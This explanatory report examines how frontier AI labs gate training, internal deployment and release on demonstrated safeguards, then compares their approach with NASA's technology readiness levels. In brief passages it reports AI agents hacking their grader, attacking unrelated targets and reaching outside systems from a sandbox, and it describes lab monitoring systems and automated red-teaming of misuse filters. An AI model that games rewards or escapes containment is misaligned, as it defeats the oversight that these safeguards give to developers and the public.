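# Putting safety readiness before capability advances inside an AI lab

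## What does it mean for safety to come before capability in an AI lab?

An AI lab that puts safety before capability does not make its models more capable, or give a more capable model a new job, until it has shown that its protections against the resulting dangers work. This principle matters mostly for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, and so for a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most discussion concerns two kinds of danger. People may misuse a model, for instance to break into computer networks or to make a biological weapon. Developers may also lose control of a model because it pursues something they did not intend and they notice too late or cannot stop it.

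Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both supported some version of the principle in 2026. Stated so generally, it is easy to endorse, and almost nothing a lab does would count as breaking it. Holding a lab to it requires knowing which step the safeguards must precede and how much evidence is enough.

### The stages of a model's life

In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips, and it gives the network broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. The network does not act on anything at this point. The main worry is theft, since anyone who copies the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) has the model. Developers therefore guard the weights, and they can also remove hazardous material from the training text.

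In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts huge numbers of tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. Many of these tasks involve running code and using software tools, so the model already takes actions during RL, some of them bad. It may learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also act beyond what anyone intended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the grader.

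The usual safeguard here is containment, which means running the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment with little or no internet access) and monitoring what it does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more computing. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, enough for a hurried research team to notice.

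Internal deployment begins when the lab's own staff and systems start using the model, whether or not it is later released to the public. Engineers delegate coding and experiments to it, so it works close to the company's most sensitive systems, including those that produce its successors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, pairs this stage with alignment tests and close monitoring. Public release then opens the model to a vast number of strangers, some of them hostile. Labs typically add a misuse filter at that point to block requests such as those for help with a pathogen.

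All of these measures are safeguards, meaning that they lower the risk from a model. OpenAI sorts its safeguards into three categories. Alignment makes harmful actions less likely, security limits what a model can reach, and monitoring lets staff detect problems and respond to them.

A readiness gate is a decision point that work may not pass until the lab has produced specified evidence about its safeguards. Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that staff could not use Astra, a frontier model then in development, more broadly until it had gone through an alignment evaluation. The most demanding kind of evidence at a gate is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases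 for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Westover (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

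### The rule as an inequality

For every hazard, the readiness a lab has already shown must be at least the readiness that the next step's capability will require. In symbols:

$$R_h(t) \ge N_h(c_s) \quad \text{for every } h \in H$$

- $s$ is the next capability advance: a training run, the start of internal deployment, or a release.
- $t$ is the moment at which the lab would begin $s$.
- $H$ is the set of hazards, such as theft of the weights or a model-assisted cyberattack, and $h$ is any one of them.
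- $c_s$ is the capability the lab will have once $s$ is complete, counting both what the model can do and what it has access to.
- $R_h(t)$ is the safety readiness against $h$ at time $t$, meaning how far the lab has shown, under realistic conditions, that the relevant safeguards work.
- $N_h(c_s)$ is the readiness that capability $c_s$ requires against $h$, on the same scale as $R_h$.

If the inequality fails for even one hazard, the lab does not take the step. Strong protection against one hazard does not offset weak protection against another, so excellent misuse filters cannot make up for model weights that a competent burglar could copy.

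The lab must have its evidence at the start of the step, but the capability in question arrives only at the end. This causes little trouble before a release, because the model already exists and the lab can test it. Before a training run, however, the lab has to forecast $c_s$, and if the forecast is too low, it will learn that it broke the rule only after it has trained the model.

The inequality is a stricter version of an idea from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). In Carlsmith's terms, a developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful systems it has developed or deployed, and its "safety range" is the most powerful systems it can develop or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith's range depends on what a developer *can* do safely, whereas $R_h$ counts only what it has demonstrated. The two can differ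 widely. For example, a company might be able to contain a model if every employee did everything right, but no large company has sustained that for long.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the picture leaves out three things: capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of probability, and a developer who could build something safely may still choose an unsafe way to build it. Treating each hazard separately helps a little with the first. The probability is included in $N_h$, so someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable when setting it.

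A lab that does not satisfy the inequality can raise $R_h$ by improving and testing its safeguards, or it can hold back $c_s$. Carlsmith calls these safety progress and capability restraint, and adds risk evaluation, the ability to tell where the lab stands. They cannot fully replace one another. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that safety work takes time at every stage, even if AI systems come to do most of it, so a lab that never restrains capability is betting that it will always have that time. A lab can also satisfy the inequality by quietly lowering $N_h$, which takes no work but does not make anyone safer.

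### Four rules that are easy to confuse

Putting safety first at a lab can mean spending more on safety, keeping safety work on pace with capability, having safeguards in place before release, or having them in place before training and internal use. A lab can meet some of these standards but not others.

In an invented example, a lab's readiness for one hazard, a model breaking out of its test environment, is scored from 0 to 5. In January, the lab's current model requires a readiness of 2, but the lab has shown only 1. In March, still at 1, the lab starts RL on a successor that will require 4. Staff begin using the successor in June, when the lab has shown 3. The lab reaches 4 in October and releases the successor the same week. Over the year, it has doubled its safety budget.

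| Rule | Test | Result for this lab |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more on safety | Does the budget rise? | Pass: it doubled |
| Keep pace with capability | Does shown readiness rise as fast as required readiness? | Pass, January to June: both rose by 2 |
| Safeguards before release | Is $R_h \ge N_h$ on release day? | Pass: 4 against 4 |
| Safeguards before training or internal use | Is $R_h \ge N_h$ when each of these begins? | Fail twice: 1 against 4 in March, 3 against 4 in June |

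The spending rule measures what a lab puts into safety and ignores capability, so a lab can double its budget while its models triple in ability. Requiring safety to keep pace with capability is better, but a lab that begins behind can do that for years and never catch up, because keeping pace only preserves the initial gap. This lab was one point short in both January and June.

Most of the disagreement is over the last two rows. Between March and October the invented lab ran a model that it had not shown it could contain, and a breakout in July would have done its damage regardless of the evidence on release day. Westover makes the same objection to schemes that block only dangerous deployments, since thieves may steal a model, or the recipe for it, from a company that never deploys it. And a lab that plans to slow down only when danger is close is relying on a procedure it has never tested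 under those conditions. OpenAI already uses both rules, at different levels of danger. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical".

The strict rule could stall a lab indefinitely, because some safeguards may be impossible to test without a model capable enough to strain them. Amodei thinks this objection was strong in 2023, when studying the models of the day to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but is weak in 2026, because current models misbehave in instructive ways. OpenAI's practice in August 2026 suggests a partial answer. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale to validate safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. How well the rule works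 then depends on how well evidence from a small run carries over to a large one, which is an empirical question.

### From Bostrom to the statements of 2026

The idea comes from differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Bostrom doubted that societies could block a dangerous technology permanently, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. His advice was addressed to civilisation as a whole and did not include thresholds or gates.

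The "if-then" commitments of 2023 applied the principle of safety before capability to individual companies. A developer pledges in advance that *if* a model has a stated capability, *then* it will apply stated safeguards or stop. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI published a draft in December. Labs can test for the trigger, but the test usually needs a finished or half-finished model, so the condition tends to be met after the training that a strict safety-first rule would have governed.

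By the summer of 2026, the word in use was "pacing". More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level get built. Their definition covers timing and does not mention safeguards. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) complained that no one knew what the word meant, and used it to mean going faster when security and resilience are comfortable and slower when they are not.

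OpenAI wrote on 18 August that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead of those risks", meaning the risks of developing and testing more capable models internally. This requires safety to come first but doesn't limit how fast a lab can move, so a lab whose safeguards improved rapidly could then advance its capabilities rapidly too. However, a standard is something a lab requires, which makes it $N_h$ rather than $R_h$, and a lab can raise its requirements without coming any closer to meeting them. OpenAI added that it had slowed down to meet its standards, so it probably meant that its actual safeguards must stay ahead. Lehane removed some of the doubt in September by writing that safeguards themselves must stay ahead of capabilities, and that a lab should slow capability growth if it can't otherwise meet a safety bar.

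OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November, went further, proposing that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, and that there should be evolving limits on how far superintelligence outstrips people. Stephen Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is unfair to the demand for safeguards, which could stop a lab from advancing, but only if someone other than the lab had a say in what counts as sufficient.

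In September, Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the improvement of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This did not mean halting training, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Taken literally, "keep up" is the second rule in the table, though a lab could halve its speed and still train a model it cannot contain.

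Amodei's fuller proposals come closer to making capability advances conditional on safety. In the September essay, he proposes that companies take adequate time to safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. In passages of the November essay that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he proposes requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and letting government block either one if the risk to the public is unacceptable. But Amodei also treats slowing down as a goal in its own right at this stage, whereas OpenAI treats it as what a lab does when its safeguards fall behind. A lab with excellent safeguards and no intention of slowing down would satisfy OpenAI's August sentence but not Amodei, who wants the whole industry to slow down.

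## What do the leading labs' own rules require?

A lab's frontier safety framework is the closest thing it has to a binding rule, whereas essays by its chief executive are not binding. The framework is a published document that sets capability thresholds and the stronger safeguards the lab requires at each one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write and interpret their own framework, and can revise it. Anthropic began with the strictest promise of the three but has since moved a long way from it.

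### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Each level came with a list of protections. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it had the protections for that model's level, it would stop training until they were ready. It also set a sixfold safety buffer between its current models and dangerous ones, measured in computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

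According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company first dropped the buffer, in October 2024, because it judged the science of testing models too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Staff would instead argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to run frequent tests rather than good ones. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand.

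Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and most of the reasons were decent. After all of them, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained the central promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. As written, this was the strict rule, which required safeguards before training.

By February 2026, the thresholds were becoming hard to apply. The policy required Anthropic to write a detailed case about misalignment once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked, and it replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

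Version 3 has no unconditional promise to pause. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The obligation lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The duty to stop depended on Anthropic's safeguards in the 2025 wording, and the 2026 wording makes it depend on competitors' progress as well.

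Readers noticed, and in April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The current text goes slightly further, saying the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover. That may well be sincere, but a promise to consider pausing does not require the company to pause.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one careful lab stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that a fixed list of controls for future models is too rigid, and that a lab should instead commit to making a certain kind of argument about risk.

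The first reason is serious, but it is a better argument for an exception when rivals are reckless than for removing the default. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy already had such an exception, which let the company loosen its requirements if others pressed ahead without equivalent protections. To use it, the company would have had to identify such a rival and explain its decision.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. He accepted that nobody can list every red line in advance, but thought being unable to name any was a bad sign. He is right that Anthropic judges its own argument, since the final determination is made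 by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy. However, the policy does commit Anthropic to publishing its reasoning, so outsiders can challenge it.

### What Anthropic requires of itself now

Anthropic's current policy lists four capability thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. For each one, Anthropic states its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans and recommendations differ most for automated research and development. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Its own plans are security research, comprehensive logging, alignment assessments and stronger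 testing of its misuse filters, and it says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

A model meets the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or if it expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Suppose that in a normal year computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective scale grows by a factor of 9. A doubled rate fits two such years into one:

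$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much AI help, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. In July, the company added that the threshold is not met if AI assistance only offsets a slowdown from other causes. A lab could therefore hand most of its research to its models and stay below this threshold, as long as overall progress held steady. The threshold for misaligned AI would have to cover that danger.

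On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the automated-research threshold. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had already questioned the timing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

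Crossing this threshold changes little. Anthropic must get an outside review if its report on such a model omits information that matters for judging the risk. The first condition for a mandatory delay, having a highly capable model, is probably also met, since such a model is by definition one that crosses this threshold. But the delay also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, which Anthropic will rarely have while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength. If every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic must match them, and delay until it does. The policy requires no delay if a close rival has poor safeguards, which is the case that most worries people.

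For ordinary steps, the main evidence is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For internal deployment, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after it determines that a model already in use poses significantly greater risks, so the analysis can appear after deployment. In a goal archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic also said that the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before an alignment audit is complete, as long as staff finish the audit within a reasonable time. Anthropic retired that goal in October.

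*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had made a stricter decision to stop general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. He also writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July text as its current policy.

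### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since version 3, Anthropic has also kept a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with dates. The company calls it a "forcing function", meaning a way to make departments with competing priorities finish something difficult. It promises to report whether it met each goal and to try not to weaken one merely because it is failing. These were the goals Anthropic listed on 19 October 2026:

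- **15 December 2026:** a policy proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's.
- **1 January 2027:** a system that investigates attempted misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some products.
- **1 January 2027:** central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for threats from outsiders, staff or the models themselves.
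- **15 January 2027:** a policy framework for targeting the pace of AI development.
- **1 July 2027:** a strong majority of the items on a long list of security improvements.

The framework due on 15 January is for policymakers and will not set a speed limit for Anthropic. Anthropic's existing proposals concentrate on blocking the deployment of dangerous systems, but the company now thinks governments may need to address the speed of development itself, because automated research could outrun both safety work and regulation. Anthropic can also meet the goal by publishing an explanation of why it decided to propose nothing.

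The Roadmap has already led to some useful work. Anthropic set out to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to try, and finished almost three months early. On eight questions put to three generations of filter, the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. It took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the outsiders.

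Anthropic revised other goals. It postponed a study of extreme security measures from May to September to free people for other security work, then completed most of it without the planned focus on physical controls. In October, it retired its only alignment goal, and it has not yet set another with a date. It reported that checking a sample of training data against Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave, had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

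Anthropic can miss any goal on the Roadmap and keep training, so none of them is a readiness gate. The company forecast that AI might dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, but the broad security upgrade is not due until July of that year.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is closer to a conventional set of gates. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability.

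| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
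| AI self-improvement | Is worth a very good mid-career research engineer for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes an existing danger considerably worse, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. For a High model, OpenAI requires only suitable security during development and leaves the other safeguards until deployment. It wants all the safeguards in place while a Critical model is being developed, even if it never plans to release the model.

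The requirements differ because a Critical model can do damage from inside the lab. OpenAI's examples include a model that hacks the company's own infrastructure, and research that accelerates until staff can no longer identify new risks in time. Harm from a High model mostly requires a malicious user, whom filters at release can obstruct. OpenAI made one exception for models rated High in cybersecurity, which also need safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment because they might get past the sandbox and monitors that every other protection depends on.

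For each Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in 2025. Taken alone, this rule would allow work to resume once the standard was written, but other parts of the framework require safeguards that actually reduce the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

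OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It makes approval for continued development and internal use conditional on the remaining risk falling within acceptable levels, with a safety margin. One way to provide that margin is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule it out. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the risk acceptable and what might invalidate that justification. If the risk is too high, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model, but the passage does not specify what happens to development. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its practice beyond what the law requires.

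### OpenAI's changes from August 2026

By August, OpenAI's 2025 rules no longer fitted its models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cyber test. The company considered its original framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, and was preparing a new version. It paused its largest training run but continued at smaller scale, although the 2025 instruction to halt does not distinguish between scales.

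OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases moved the gate into training. They call for structured documentation of every frontier reinforcement learning run, including those whose model is below Critical. This documentation is weaker evidence than a full safety case, because a team can describe its containment and monitoring carefully without showing that they would hold against the model it is about to produce.

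In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, OpenAI added reviews over the rest of a model's life. A model must pass one before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The 2025 framework had no general review before staff use, so the change matters most for a model that is dangerous in the company's own systems but has not reached Critical. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, had said in August that OpenAI's requirements vary with the level of risk. That is sensible, but it gives the people who set the level a lot of control over how strict each review is.

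### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Its approach to models that might undermine human control is more exploratory. The company runs early warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels.

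Once a model reaches a capability level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before external launch, which analyzes in detail how the company has reduced the risk to something manageable. The 2025 version of its rules extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the advanced levels for AI research. A safety case is a more demanding form of evidence than OpenAI's documentation or Anthropic's periodic reports. But the requirement does not apply to the training run that produces the model, and internal bodies judge whether the case is good enough.

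The labs' early policies contained more about stopping. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them and found conditions for halting both development and deployment if mitigations fell short. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model set off a warning before the mitigations were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or add other protocols, which meant it could avoid a pause.

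### If a rival goes ahead without safeguards

All three labs' rules let them relax their safety requirements if other developers do less. OpenAI's provision is the most precise. It may lower its requirements for a type of capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced or released a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. That last condition requires little if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

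Google DeepMind is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it said that some mitigations lose much of their value to society unless the whole field applies them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It set no standard of proof and did not promise to announce a change.

OpenAI must prove that a rival is behaving badly before it may relax its requirements, whereas Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are behaving well. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also report on its competitors' safeguards and on what it has done to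 press for regulation. These requirements are a real burden, but none of them stops a training run by itself.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI would prefer common rules. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate, and OpenAI has promised to work towards international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

### The gates side by side

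The table gives Google DeepMind's rules as of 2025.

| Lab | Gated step | Evidence required | Who decides | Permitted exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of a significantly more capable model | Published risk analysis | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | May argue that rivals make its added risk small, if board and Trust approve |
| Anthropic | Development of a highly capable model | Strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Binding only with a clear lead; must match rivals if all of them have strong safeguards |
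| OpenAI | Release of a High model | Sufficient safeguards against severe harm | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks them, on three conditions |
| OpenAI | Further development of a Critical model | Safeguards and security meeting a Critical standard | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Same clause about rivals |
| OpenAI | Continuing a frontier training run; staff use; release | Safety documentation for training; a review before each later move | OpenAI | Full safety cases not yet compulsory for training |
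| Google DeepMind | External launch at a critical level; large internal deployment at advanced AI-research levels | Safety case | Internal governance bodies | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |

OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the last two of the four rules set out earlier, one for models at its High capability level and the other for models at Critical. Since August, the company has been extending the stricter rule to less dangerous models, but with documentation and reviews in place of demonstrated readiness. Google DeepMind requires safeguards before release and, for models that are very good at AI research, before large-scale internal use. It has not adopted the requirement about training.

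Anthropic's written policy contained the strict rule until February 2026. The policy is now closest to keeping safety in pace with capability. Under it, Anthropic sets safety goals, reports on them and continues to advance. For chemical and biological weapons, it still promises at least its ASL-3 protections, which is close to requiring safeguards before release. The strict rule still applies if Anthropic has a clear lead, which is unlikely. Anthropic's chief executive argues harder for slowing down than any other lab's, yet the company has a weaker written duty to stop than OpenAI. Its policy did not require it to hold back new models in November, as it decided to do.

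## How do space and defence programmes judge whether a technology is ready?

Every gate in the labs' rules depends on someone deciding that a safeguard is good enough, but the labs have no common scale for that decision. Space and defence programmes have for decades judged technologies on a common scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). The scale runs from 1, where researchers have reported a basic principle, to 9, where the finished system has worked on a real mission. An agency using it can, for example, forbid full development of anything below level 6, and outsiders can check whether the agency complied.

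### The nine levels

Stanley Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the technology readiness scale in the 1970s and published it in 1989 with seven levels. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces it to a disagreement between researchers and mission planners over what counted as proof that a technology was ready. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) describes a later version with nine levels in detail. Since 2001, the US Defense Department has required new procurement programmes to use the scale.

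The table shows a new solar-cell material for spacecraft moving up the scale. The level 5 test is Mankins's example, and the other rows extend it.

| Level | What the developers have | The solar-cell material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle, observed and reported | Physicists measure how well the material turns light into current |
| 2 | An idea for an application | Engineers propose it for satellites, without any test |
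| 3 | Proof of concept, by analysis and experiment | One cell in a laboratory gives roughly the predicted power |
| 4 | Components that work together in a laboratory | Several cells wired together on a bench give useful power |
| 5 | Components that work in a relevant environment | A section of array, with its power supply and supports, works in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | A prototype that works in a relevant environment | A nearly complete array works under the main stresses of spaceflight |
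| 7 | A prototype that works in the operational environment | An array of nearly full size works in orbit |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by tests | The array for the actual satellite passes its tests |
| 9 | The finished system, proven in use | The satellite flies, and the array powers it |

Levels 5 and 6 both require tests in a "relevant environment". The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress, defines this as an environment that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real operation. Engineers have to work out what those are for each technology. For a radiator that sheds heat through droplets of liquid, Mankins thought the combination of weightlessness, vacuum and temperature would decide whether it worked. No chamber on Earth reproduces all three,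 so that radiator could reach level 6 only in orbit.

Mankins expected level 8 to be the most expensive level for most technologies, and level 7 to cost a significant fraction of that. Because of this cost, programmes often skipped level 7 unless a technology was both risky and essential to the mission. Sometimes a whole mission serves as the prototype for later ones, as the Mars Pathfinder rover did for small rovers based on its design.

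A rating applies to a particular version of a technology in a particular use. Mankins wrote that a new engine for an existing reusable rocket would have to start below the rocket's level 9. An unchanged technology can also become less ready if someone moves it to a harsher setting. GAO found that programme officials tend to overlook this when they have used a technology successfully for years.

### How an assessment works

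The programme manager drafts the assessment plan and usually recruits the assessors, typically three to five specialists. When the assessment will inform a decision to proceed, GAO wants them to come from outside the programme, such as from a government laboratory or university, and to sign statements of independence. If the field is too small to supply outside assessors, an independent board can review the team's work. Before rating anything, the team and the manager agree on what evidence they will accept: how many tests, whether an expert must watch them, and what result counts as success. This makes it harder to relax the criteria after a disappointing test.

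The team doesn't have time to assess every component, so it concentrates on critical technologies. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and if the system needs it to meet performance requirements within budget and on schedule. The manager proposes a list, normally by going through a breakdown of the entire product, and the team confirms or changes it. GAO advises the team to record why it left out the other technologies.

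That record matters because a technology left off the list never gets a bad rating. In 2015, the Navy assessed its $126 billion programme to build 12 Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines. GAO found that the Navy had not listed several technologies as critical, so Congress may have lacked a full picture of the risk while it committed more and more money. The Army made a similar mistake with the Crusader artillery system, partly because it took technologies it had long experience with for granted. A list can also be too long, which draws money and attention away from the few items that need them.

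For each critical technology, the team examines what the developers tested and how far the test conditions differed from real use. It reads the reports and interviews the people who ran the tests. At level 3, laboratory measurements that match predictions may be enough. At level 6, the team needs results from a prototype close to the final design in performance, weight and volume, along with an account of any problems. It also checks that the developers repeated the tests often enough for the results to be statistically significant. If the tests were too unrealistic or inconclusive, the team can decline to give a rating.

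Each technology gets its own level. If a programme has so many technologies that the team must group them, each group takes the level of its least mature member. If the manager disputes a rating, the report includes both views and the evidence for each, and senior officials respond in writing. Ratings can fall as well as rise. When the US government committed to a new series of polar weather satellites, only one of 14 critical technologies was mature, and further testing showed that another was less mature than people had thought.

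A manager with an immature technology can switch to a more mature alternative, relax the requirement, or keep developing the technology. The third choice calls for a maturation plan, which sets out the work, its cost and the readiness level the technology should reach by each milestone. The plan also names a backup and the results that would lead the programme to give up on the technology. GAO considers it unacceptable to find that a technology is immature and then assume it will mature on schedule.

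The Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft entered development with none of its four critical technologies mature, but it had a mature backup for each. After a 2006 assessment confirmed that the technologies were immature, the programme changed all four. The contract still grew by $1.2 billion, and GAO could not say how the original technologies would have turned out.

### The gates and where they stand in 2026

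The best-known gate is Milestone B, where a US defence programme enters engineering and manufacturing development and the government begins to commit large sums. Until December 2024, a major programme could pass only if the responsible official certified, based on an independent review, that its technology had been shown to work in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6. The official could waive this requirement if applying it would keep the department from meeting critical national security objectives, but had to send Congress the reasons in writing within 30 days. After a waiver, the programme's budget documents had to state prominently that it had not met the certification requirements, until it met them.

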